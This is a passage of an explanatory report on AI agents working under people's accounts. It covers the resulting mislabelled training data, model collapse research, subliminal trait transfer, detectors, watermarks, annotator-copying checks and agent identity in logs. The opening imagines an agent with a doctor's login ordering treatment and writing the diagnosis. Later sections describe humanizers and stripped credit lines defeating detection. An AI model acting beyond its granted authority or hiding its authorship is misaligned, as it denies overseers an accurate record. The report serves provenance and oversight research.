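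An AI agent with a doctor's login could cause both kinds of error at once by ordering a treatment and writing the diagnosis that later serves as the label. Another doctor could review the chart and correct the diagnosis, but couldn't tell from it what would have happened without the treatment. An analyst who thought the first doctor had ordered the treatment independently might not realise that the agent had influenced the outcome.

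## Does mislabelled model output lead to model collapse?

Agents fill in single labels, such as a diagnosis in a record, but they also write whole programs, reports and emails. If these enter a training corpus under people's names, the next model learns from them how people write. Over several generations of models, the quality or variety of their output can decline, which researchers call model collapse. No published experiment seems to have tested this with misattributed records. But in most model collapse experiments, training treats model output exactly like human data, which is also what happens when a log records an agent's work under a person's name.

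Total collapse looks unlikely as long as developers keep their old data and people keep supplying new data. The loss of rare cases and variety is a more realistic danger.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three describe an increase in the model's average error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit over successive generations of models. Four describe changes in what the model produces: its variety shrinks towards zero, rare cases disappear, whole categories disappear or blur together, or it produces things that never occur in real data. Under the remaining definition, enlarging the dataset improves the model less than it used to.

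The same result can therefore count as collapse in one paper and not in another. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a generator of face images partly on its own output. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and they called this collapse because the error had increased. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) cites the same graph as evidence that collapse is avoidable, because the error had stopped increasing.

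### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest example uses a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), which two numbers describe completely: its mean and its variance, a measure of spread. Each generation has three steps:

1. Draw 100 samples from the current curve.
2. Compute the mean and variance of these samples.
3. Use the two numbers as the next curve and throw the samples away.

The variance in step 2 is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the computed variance is on average only 99/100 of the real one. The same shrinkage happens in every generation:

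expected variance after *t* generations = 0.99^*t* × original variance

This leaves 90% after 10 generations and 37% after 100.

Statisticians often correct for this shrinkage by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they estimate the variance. The average variance over many runs then stays at its original value, but only because the variance grows a lot in a few runs. In the median run, the variance still falls by about 1% per generation, to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations.

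*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the corrected variance and proves that it falls to zero with probability 1, and that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the real one grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these are separate failures. The distance grows because each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount and nothing pulls it back.

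Rare cases can disappear much sooner than the variance does. If 1% of real records are of an unusual kind, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, a model that only reproduces the proportions in its data will never produce that kind again. Repeated sampling eventually leaves only one kind, and each kind's chance of being the one left equals its original share. The unusual kind therefore has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

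Total collapse takes many generations with a large dataset, because the expected number of generations grows in proportion to the number of data points. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that with all the text now available, people could train trillions of models before they noticed the collapse starting. But a large dataset also has rare cases that appear only once or twice, and one round of sampling can lose those.

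### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The fine-tuned model generated the next 64 tokens after every block, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

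Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on model output lost 20 to 28 points of this improvement. The loss was minor when each generation also got a random 10% of the original data, though these models trained for twice as many passes through the data. In one example without original data, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

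The paper defines early collapse as losing information about rare cases, and late collapse as ending up with something very unlike the original data, often with much less variety. In the experiment, later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in the 2023 version of the work rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which is real damage but not error that grows without limit.

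The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the damage worse. Beam search had caused much more drift than ordinary sampling in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition to check whether repeated phrases explained their result, but this doubled the perplexity.

### Keeping the old data

The main objection to this experiment is that developers rarely throw away all their human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two approaches, replacing the data in each generation and adding the new output to all earlier data. They define collapse as error that grows without limit.

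For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of variables, they calculated the error exactly. The first model's error comes from random noise in its labels. Each later model learns from labels that the previous one produced, with fresh noise added. The table gives the error after *n* generations as a multiple of the first model's:

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a dataset *n* times as large | Keep everything |
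|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| In the long run | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

When the developer keeps everything, the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/*n* as much and adds 1/*n*² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The middle column shows that a larger dataset isn't enough if all of it comes from the latest model.

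The proof assumes that the models' mistakes are random and cancel out on average. A model that calls every woman in a hospital photo a nurse makes the same mistake each time, so the limit of 1.64 doesn't apply to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left open what happens when models always give their most likely answer.

The researchers also ran experiments with three kinds of model. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models' error rose when the researchers replaced the data and stayed level or fell when they kept it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this test were synthetic. A model of molecular shapes behaved similarly over eight generations, though most of the damage from replacement came in the first synthetic round.

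The third experiment, with a generator of face images, is less reassuring. Replacing the data eventually led the generator to produce a single type of face. Keeping the data slowed this considerably, but the error still rose. The faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, confirmed that replacement leads to collapse in three further settings, including language-model fine-tuning. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved for simple models that collapse is almost certain in any single run, not just on average, unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the earlier data.

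Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that keeping the original data in the training set prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also show that without some of those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even with the original data.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. This is a good argument about pre-training, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, but it is weaker for products that learn from recent use. For example, Cursor collects new sessions for each version of its coding agent, which is closer to replacement, although its users still influence the rewards.

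### Can 1% of synthetic data spoil the rest?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that even 1% synthetic data in a training set can lead to collapse, meaning that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model. The theory covers supervised regression, where a model learns to predict numbers from labelled examples.

Even such a small share can matter when there are many ratings. Suppose people give a product 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, while a model gives it 7. If the model supplies 1% of the ratings, the recorded average settles at 5.02. With 100 ratings, the random error is about 0.2, so the extra 0.02 is unimportant. By 10,000 ratings, the random error has also fallen to 0.02, and collecting more helps very little because the error from the model stays the same.

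In this example, the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows, and the model keeps the same bias. If newer models came closer to human ratings, the error would shrink again. The remaining error can also be too small to matter. Dohmatob and colleagues call the effect a "critical performance degradation". That description is fair if a developer relies on ever larger datasets for progress, but the effect doesn't make the model useless.

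About 5% of the "human" pull requests in AIDev showed signs of AI involvement. A corpus like this could lead to collapse in this sense without anyone noticing a fault in the model.

The kind of synthetic data also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that, in a single round of training, model-rephrased text often helped when mixed with natural text in suitable proportions. Textbook-style text written from scratch by a model often did harm, even when most of the data were natural. Misattributed records could resemble either kind, since some people ask an agent to tidy up their draft and others let it write everything.

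### When nobody knows which data are synthetic

Much of the theory assumes that developers can separate human data from synthetic data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) drops this assumption, so it is closer to the problem of misattributed records. It returns to the bell curve example but keeps all the old samples. In each round, some new samples come from people and the rest from the current model, and the developer fits a new curve without knowing which are which.

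They prove that the fitted curve approaches the real one for any fixed human share above zero. The share can even decline towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share that falls to 22% by round 100 and 11% by round 10,000 declines slowly enough if it continues at that pace, but one that falls to 10% and then 1% over the same rounds declines too fast. Collapse here means that the estimates never reach the truth. Even with no new human data, the expected squared error of the mean stays below twice its starting value.

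The human share has a large effect on speed. If *a* is the synthetic share of new data and *N* the number of samples, the squared error of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* when *a* is below one half, and to 1/*N*^(2(1 − *a*)) when it is above. This has the same exponent as Hardt's formula for how quickly new human labels correct an error. It gives the following amounts of data:

| Synthetic share of new data | Total data needed to halve the squared error |
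|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10^15 times |

Suppose a developer believes that 40% of the new data are synthetic, but half of the 60% counted as human also came from agents. The true synthetic share is 70%, so halving the error takes about 3.2 times as much data instead of twice as much.

The benefit of identifying every synthetic sample follows the same pattern. It stays limited when models supply less than half of the new data, but grows with the dataset when they supply more. If 90% to 95% of a million samples were synthetic, identifying the human ones would be worth about as much as having 1,000 times as many human samples. AI had written about 90% of the pull requests at one firm described earlier. The formula can't be applied directly to code that colleagues or tests have checked, but it suggests labels matter most at firms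 like this.

Turgeman and Tirer repeatedly trained an image generator on small pictures, and the results mostly matched the theory. The generator improved on its starting point whenever some of the new pictures were real. But when a large share of them were synthetic, it stopped improving after a while, which the theory doesn't predict.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible, which is true if the original data are gone and nobody adds more. But in Turgeman and Tirer's calculations with 90% synthetic data, the error of the mean rose by 25% and then declined as human samples accumulated.

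Errors in classification can be more permanent. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary training, which picks the rule that best fits all the labels. Suppose an unusual input makes up 1% of cases and the first dataset has 100 examples. The input then has a 37% chance of being missing from that dataset, in which case the first model has to guess its label. If it guesses wrong, it will supply the wrong label in later rounds while people supply the right one.

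Ordinary training follows the majority label. If the model supplies 80% of the labels, there is at least a 60% chance that the correct labels never catch up, though they eventually do if it supplies less than half. Amin and colleagues want the error to approach zero, but it stalls when the correct labels never catch up. The input is rare, so the average error stays small and a developer could easily overlook the problem.

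They also give a method that works at any synthetic share below 100%. Any label that differs from what the previous model would have output must have come from a person. These disagreements show where the model is wrong, even though the source of most labels remains unknown. The method requires access to the previous model, a known synthetic share, and human labels that are always correct. It would work less well on real logs, which may contain output from several models and labels from careless people.

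Models also train on each other's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define collapse as error much higher than training on the same amount of natural data would give. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, while model B trains on A's output and on human data. Both collapse, B because A's growing errors keep reaching it. If A also trains on human data, neither model collapses.

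A wrong label can hide such a connection. A developer who buys text labelled as human-written from a contractor may not know that the contractor's staff use a model, let alone what that model was trained on. Under this theory, the developer would need to know whether human data still reach every earlier model in the chain.

### Rare cases can disappear inside a stable category

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error won't increase catastrophically in pre-training, but that models will lose some rare cases and categories, though they can't say how many or how fast. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) shows that counting categories may not reveal the loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and its own output, some of it deliberately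 distorted.

After six rounds, a classifier still identified more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Distortion had pushed some pictures of other things into the "bag" category and moved real-looking bags away from its centre. A developer who only counted bags would have missed this decline.

Running many chains of six generations takes a lot of compute, so they trained single generations on different mixtures and used the results to calculate the risk of a chain failing over six generations. They counted a chain as failed if the typical examples fell below half their original share. For nine of ten simple models, the predicted failure rates were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a standard diffusion model whose behaviour changed over the generations, the predictions were off by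 16.4 points.

The experiments were small, and the researchers knew exactly how many real examples each round contained. If some of those examples had come from a model, the forecast would probably have been too optimistic. A similar loss could happen in a code corpus, where agents might keep the number of programs in an uncommon language steady while the solutions its experienced users prefer become rarer.

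### Traits that pass on without visible damage

A model's output can also change the next model without making it worse, as in an effect called subliminal learning. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), which Xie and Hu summarise, a "teacher" model learned to prefer owls through fine-tuning or an instruction. It then generated data unrelated to owls. A "student" model trained on this data came to prefer owls too, even after the researchers had filtered the data to check its format.

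The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. It occurred with images as well as text, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. So far the evidence mainly concerns a single round, and Xie and Hu consider it an open question whether the traits last through several.

A company could meet this condition unintentionally if its coding agent works under customers' names and the company later fine-tunes the same base model on those customers' code. If the agent had picked up an unwanted habit, the next version might inherit it even from code that looks good. Removing only the bad code wouldn't reliably help, but removing all of the agent's code would. Nobody seems to have tested this with real logs, where human edits and other models' output would dilute the signal.

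Average error and counts of rare cases may both miss such a trait, so the company would have to suspect it and then test for it directly. Training on output from another company's agent appears to carry less of this risk, though the student model can still copy anything visible in the text.

### Which remedies depend on knowing the source

Some remedies work without any knowledge of where a record came from, while others rely on it:

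| Remedy | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Remove model output | Which records are synthetic |
| Give model output less weight | Which records are synthetic, or the synthetic share of each batch |
| Keep a fixed share of human data | Which records in a sufficient supply are human |
| Learn from disagreements with the previous model | The previous model and the synthetic share |
| Keep all the old data | Nothing about the source |
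| Generate varied output through ordinary sampling | Nothing about the source, but the developer must control the generating model |
| Penalise overly complex models (regularisation) | Nothing about the source |

Misattributed records weaken the first three remedies to different degrees. A filter that removes records by agent name misses anything an agent did under a person's name. If a developer reserves 10% of the training set for human data and a third of those records are misattributed, human data makes up only 6.7% of the set.

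Giving human records more weight can still help when some labels are wrong. Suppose a log holds 80 records labelled as a model's and 20 labelled as human, but 5 of those 20 are really the model's. If the developer counts each record labelled as human four times, human data appear to have half the total weight but really have 37.5%, compared with 15% without weighting. Amin and colleagues use a coarser version that gives the original human batch full weight and reduces the weight of every later batch according to its synthetic share. They prove that this beats equal weights when the synthetic share is high enough.

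Keeping old data requires only storage, but it also preserves old mistakes. Varied sampling is limited because a developer can't control how other companies' agents write.

Using an archive from before chatbots became common avoids much of the problem of identifying model output, since developers only need a reliable date. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading AI companies already have such archives. But developers still need recent human data to learn how people use a programming language that appeared last year, or which of two new replies they prefer.

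## Can the origin of a record be worked out afterwards?

A developer who needs recent human data may have only existing logs in which agents worked under people's names. Whether the agents' records can be identified depends mostly on how much each record contains. A pull request contains a title, a description, commit messages and code, any of which may show an agent's habits. A survey answer contains only its wording, and a choice between two replies contains only a single letter.

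### Recognising coding agents by their habits

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) searches for credit lines and session links to identify several agents. This method works only as long as those traces last, though an agent's style may remain after they are removed.

Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents. The classifier used 41 features, such as description length, the number of bullet points and how evenly the change was spread across files. It identified the agents with an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that combines precision (how often the classifier is right when it names an agent) with recall (the share of that agent's pull requests it finds).

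The 97.2% is a weighted average, and Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests. The unweighted average over the five agents is about 89%. For Claude Code, which commits under the developer's own account, precision was 82% but recall was 57%. The classifier misclassified most of the remaining Claude Code pull requests as Devin's.

This study shows that known agents differ from each other, but it doesn't show that a classifier can tell an agent from a person. Every pull request in the data came from one of the five agents, so the classifier had no "human" option and would have attributed anything a person wrote to an agent. Ghaleb left it to future research to run tests on agent work that people had submitted as their own.

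The follow-up, *AgenTag*, added human pull requests and removed the agents' names, links and credit lines before computing any features. The removal changed how some agents' styles appeared, because a credit line turns a one-line commit message into a multi-line one. Without these lines, the share of multi-line messages fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. In the first study, Codex had appeared to write unusually detailed multi-line messages, but it actually writes the shortest messages.

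The F1 score for Claude Code was 45% with the labels removed and 72% when Ghaleb left them in. Telling agents from people worked better. On equal numbers of both, the F1 score was 89% with all the evidence and 85% with only the title and description. It was 81% for titles and descriptions from projects that were not in the classifier's training data.

With only the code, the classifier scored 65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who lets an agent write the code but writes the description of the change themselves therefore removes most of the evidence. Agents' habits also change. When Ghaleb trained the classifier on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, the score for Devin fell from 88% to 71%, although the data covered only about seven months.

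There is some evidence that the classifier finds hidden agent work. It rated 10.5% of the supposedly human pull requests as more likely an agent's. Of the 87 it flagged with the most confidence, 39% disclosed the use of an agent, compared with 5% of the whole human sample, although the classifier was not given the disclosures. But people who leave in a line crediting the agent may also leave the agent's description unedited, so the classifier probably does worse on agent work that someone has tried to hide.

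### Detecting text that a model wrote

Detectors have become very good at recognising text that a model wrote from start to finish. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 36,427 documents, including essays, news and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with a simple prompt, and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each found 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

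These documents averaged about 750 words. Survey answers and commit messages are usually much shorter, so a detector has less text to analyze.

Results were weaker for shared work. When a model had written or edited a text based on a person's ideas, the leading models recognised the AI prose in 77% to 81% of cases. An annotator who asks a chatbot for a verdict and then explains it in their own words is closer to the reverse case, where a person writes up a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that the ideas came from a model in 98% of these texts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

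Knowing which model wrote something would help a developer correct for that model's bias. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Naming the version was much harder, and Fable 5.2 got it right for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) show in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* how the same detectors can go wrong in practice. They had a model rewrite 642 published abstracts, then ran the originals and the rewrites through two commercial detectors, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. When the model had only refined the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively.

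The researchers then put the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. After that, neither detector flagged more than 4% of the model's versions. Someone who used a model to polish their own abstract was therefore far more likely to be flagged than someone who had a model write the whole abstract and then disguised it.

The detectors were partly right about the polished abstracts, because a model had changed the wording. The prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes further than correcting grammar. But nobody can tell from a high score whether a person wrote the first draft or contributed nothing, and a dataset builder may want to keep only the text that a person drafted.

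### Watermarks

A company that controls the model can make its output easier to recognise by hiding a statistical mark in the wording. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues at Google proposed this for machine translation in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011). Translation systems learned from translated web pages, including some that software had translated. Without a mark, Google's system could mistake its own output for a human translation and learn from its own errors.

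In a simplified version of such a mark, the system finds two equally good wordings for every sentence. A secret rule assigns each wording a 0 or a 1 at random, and the system picks a wording with a 1 if there is one. About 75% of its sentences will have a 1, compared with 50% of sentences written by people.

One sentence reveals very little, but in 100 sentences the system's output will contain about 75 ones, while unmarked text will contain about 50, give or take 5. If someone rewrites 20 of the marked sentences, about 70 ones remain, which is far too many for chance. Rewriting every sentence removes the mark. Venugopal and colleagues' method also survives small edits, but making the mark easier to detect makes the output worse.

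The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). OpenAI marks text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, though its own tests show that editing can weaken the mark (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). The mark also covers code (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*), so it might survive in some Codex commits after the user has switched off the credit line.

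Few dataset builders could currently check text for a watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and the company is giving researchers access to its detector first. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026), former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson said he was disappointed that the public lacks effective detection tools. A dataset builder would also need a detector for every model that contributors might have used, and watermarks can't help identify text that models wrote before watermarking began.

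### Choices without any text

A choice between reply A and reply B can't carry a watermark either, because changing the letter would change the answer. The only evidence left of a record's origin is the pattern of the worker's choices.

One way to detect AI judgments is to look for the known biases of AI judges, such as a preference for long or confident replies. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained a detector on the judgments and features of the replies. Its F1 score was 63.9% for a single pairwise choice and 85.0% for 16 choices by the same judge.

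Detailed ratings make it easier to detect whether a model made a judgment. Given four judgments at a time, the detector was almost perfect on a dataset where each judgment rated several aspects of a reply. But when Li and colleagues mixed judgments from several models, its score on that dataset fell as low as 66.9%. Models whose judgments are closer to people's are also harder to detect, so the method may work less well as models improve.

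### Do workers agree beyond what a model predicts?

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use a different approach called peer prediction, which scores workers by comparing their answers with each other's. It needs neither correct answers nor training examples. Their version checks whether workers agree more than a model's answers would lead us to expect:

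1. The requester, who pays for the labels, has a model answer the same questions and groups the questions by its answer.
2. Within a group, the method compares a worker's answer with a colleague's answer to the same question. If they agree, the worker gains a point.
3. It then compares the worker's answer with the colleague's answer to a different question in the group. If they agree, the worker loses a point.
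4. The worker's score is the average over all their questions, with each group weighted by its size.

In a hypothetical example, the true answer is yes for 70% of the questions where the model says yes. Honest workers are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An honest worker therefore says yes to these questions 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).

Two honest workers agree on the same question if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. On different questions they agree only by chance, 0.62² + 0.38² = 52.9% of the time. The difference is about 0.15. A worker who copies the model always says yes in this group, so it makes no difference whether the colleague answered the same question or another one:

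| Pair of workers | Agree on same question | Agree on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 68% | 52.9% | 0.15 |
| An honest worker and a copier | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Grouping the questions by the model's answer is essential. Suppose the model says no to an equal number of questions and is right on 70% of those too. If the requester didn't separate the two groups, two copiers would agree on every shared question but only half the time when their answers to different questions were compared. They would score 0.50, while two honest workers would score 0.18.

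For questions with more than two possible answers, the method learns from the data which answers count as agreement. On a five-point scale, a 3 and a 4 count as agreement if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

### What the method assumes and how well it worked

The strongest guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove covers almost any form of cheating. It requires that, once the requester knows its own model's answer, a cheater's model answer adds almost no information about the truth or about other cheaters' answers. This condition did not hold in their tests. Even the same model gives somewhat different answers when asked again, and these still carry information.

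A weaker assumption is enough if cheaters are lazy, meaning they answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest without combining these approaches strategically. People's answers must remain more closely related to each other than to a model's answers, and more closely than models' answers are to each other. This generally held when the requester and the cheater used the same model, but not always when they used different ones.

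In the example, a worker might copy a second model that is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the first model's. That worker would score 0.20, which is higher than an honest worker's score. A requester who doesn't know which model the workers use can compute the score with several models and keep the lowest, but a worker who copies a model that wasn't included may still go undetected.

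Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 3,459 social media comments that workers had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies. Real datasets don't show who cheated, so the researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheats. Some of these copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer.

They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random original worker above a random cheat. Guessing gives 0.5. On the chatbot comparisons, their method's average AUC was 0.85, while none of the four other methods did better than 0.70. In the worst tenth of trials, its AUC fell to 0.77 or lower, compared with 0.45 or lower for the best of the others. On the social media comments, however, it beat the standard form of peer prediction by only 0.01 to 0.02.

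The requester often doesn't need a model's answer to every question. Answers to half the questions were usually enough to beat the standard form, and answers to a fifth were enough in the easiest cases.

Some of the original workers may have cheated too, which would make the measured AUC too low. But the simulated copiers were unusually easy to detect because they copied every answer. The five models tested are also old by now. If newer models predict people's choices better than other people do, the method could reward the wrong workers. Zhang and colleagues intend it only for tasks where human judgment is the standard.

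### What it can't catch

The method misses workers who form their own opinion and then combine it with the model's output, for example by recording yes if either answer is yes. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it saves no effort. But a conscientious annotator who asks a chatbot for a second opinion does something similar, and may change only the answers where they found the chatbot's response persuasive.

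Copying answers only on the hard questions is probably also difficult to detect, because honest workers agree less on those and the copier loses few points. These labels may matter most, since wrong labels on close comparisons damaged reward models the most in Wu's experiment.

Older methods that look for outliers can work better if there are only a few cheats, or if each uses a different model. A worker can also score low without using a model. In the example, an honest worker who is right only 60% of the time scores 0.05, closer to a copier than to a typical colleague. Someone with a sincere but unusual taste in chatbot replies could score just as low.

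### Judging workers, not clicks

Peer prediction can't show who made a single choice. On one question in the example, an honest worker paired with an honest colleague gains a point 31% of the time, loses one 16% of the time and otherwise scores 0. A copier gains a point 24% of the time and loses one just as often, so any score on that question could plausibly have come from either an honest worker or a copier.

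Averaging over many questions makes it easier to tell an honest worker from a copier. With 20 questions, the typical random error in a worker's score is about 0.15, as large as the gap between the two. With 180 questions, the average workload in the chatbot comparisons, the error falls to about 0.05.

That is enough to identify many people who copy everything, but not people who copy occasionally. The heaviest ChatGPT users on Prolific had help with about one submission in 18, and a worker who copied answers at that rate would score 0.143 instead of 0.151.

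False accusations are a serious problem when few workers copy. A test with an AUC of 0.85 might catch 80% of copiers and wrongly flag 10% of honest workers. If 50 of 1,000 workers copy, it flags 40 copiers and 95 honest workers, so about 70% of the accused are innocent. These honest workers may lose pay or access to the platform, and they can't easily prove that they made a click themselves. The dataset also loses their sincere opinions.

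An accusation can also harm someone who is later cleared. Desai and colleagues give the example of a writer who faced a public accusation of AI use in May 2026 and went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The magazine *Granta* investigated by asking Claude. The accusation didn't hold up. Few annotators could expect their case to get the same attention. When a worker gets a low score, it is safer to give them new questions under supervision or to give their labels less weight.

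The average score can help a developer estimate how much copying there was, so the developer may not need to accuse anyone. In the example, only pairs of honest workers score above zero. If a share *c* of the workers copy everything, the average score is (1 − *c*)² × 0.151. An average of 0.074 means that about 30% of the workers copied. If everyone labelled the same number of pairs, about 30% of the labels also came from the model, and a developer needs that share to calculate what people really prefer.

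This estimate depends heavily on the honest score of 0.151. If honest workers on a harder task scored only 0.10, the same average of 0.074 would mean 14% of workers copied. To measure the honest score, the developer would need a group of workers known to have answered without a model.

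## What must a log record to keep human and agent actions apart?

A developer wouldn't have to estimate how many labels came from a model if each record had stated this from the start. The pull request that Claude Code sent to Gastown from kody-w's account shows what such a record needs. It needs two records, one for Claude Code's decision to submit the code and one for the maintainers' decision to accept it. The table compares the existing record of the submission with a better one:

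| Field | Existing record | Better record |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the work | Nothing | The person who gave the instruction, or "unknown" |
| Who chose the action | kody-w as author, with Claude Code credited in a line of text | Claude Code, its model version and the session |
| What authority it had | Nothing | What the agent was allowed to do, who allowed it and until when |
| Who carried it out | kody-w's account | Claude Code, using kody-w's account |
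| How someone approved it | Nothing | A click, a standing rule, a classifier, nobody or "unknown" |
| What the person saw or changed | Nothing | The version on the screen and any edits, or "nothing" |
| Link to the data | A commit ID, which squashing replaces | A permanent ID that stays with every copy |

A log must allow "unknown" as a value for who acted. Otherwise, when that information is missing, the log falsely attributes the action to a person, as happens with Git's default author name. Recording the model version lets a developer correct for that model's bias.

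The record of the merge would name the maintainer who accepted the code and the version they reviewed.

### Giving the agent its own identity

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told the US standards agency NIST that giving agents a person's credentials had become normal. The foundation's members reported seeing this at private equity firms, where AI assistants log in to email and document systems. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

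Even when an agent has its own account, a log entry under that account shows only that its credentials were used. An agent on a developer's laptop may still be able to use the developer's login, and a person can log in as the agent. A separate account also doesn't reveal that its owner is an AI, as with the GitHub account of the agent Kai Gritun.

The login standard OAuth offers a way to name both the person and the agent. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish between impersonation, where the receiving service sees only the user, and delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity. If GitHub and Claude Code supported delegation in this form, the Gastown submission could have worked like this:

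1. Claude Code sends an authorisation server two tokens, one representing kody-w and one representing itself.
2. The server checks them and issues a new token. The "sub" (subject) field names kody-w, and the "act" (actor) field names Claude Code.
3. Claude Code submits the pull request with the new token, and GitHub can log both names.

If Claude Code sends only kody-w's token, it impersonates kody-w. The standard allows this too, and issuing tokens with two names is optional for the server.

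When one agent passes a task to another, the new agent's name goes in the "act" field and the earlier agent's name moves to a second "act" field nested inside it. Services must ignore the nested names when they decide whether to allow an action. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that OAuth has no common rules for preserving and checking this chain of names. Their draft proposes six options, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a service can verify it.

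A valid token shows that the server allowed this actor to act for this person, but not whether the person asked for this action or which model chose it. The "act" field doesn't have to identify an AI. In the standard's example, it holds an administrator's email address. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards lack a consistent way to classify actors. That version of the proposal expired on 1 November 2026.

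Approvals need their own log entries. Auth0 describes an agent that tries to export a customer list from Salesforce. The user gets a notification on their phone, and the agent receives a token for the export only if they approve. The log records whether each request was approved, denied or expired, so a timeout isn't mistaken for a refusal. An agent working on the user's laptop can't easily answer a prompt on their phone, so a logged approval is fairly good evidence that a person approved the request, though they may have tapped "approve" without reading it.

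Auth0 also recommends giving each agent run one ID and including it in the approval request, the agent's logs and its calls to other services. An investigator can then match an approval with the action that followed. If the exported data includes the ID, it could also link a training example to its original record.

### Recording who wrote each line

One pull request can contain lines from several people and models. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed a line, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes that the command can't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

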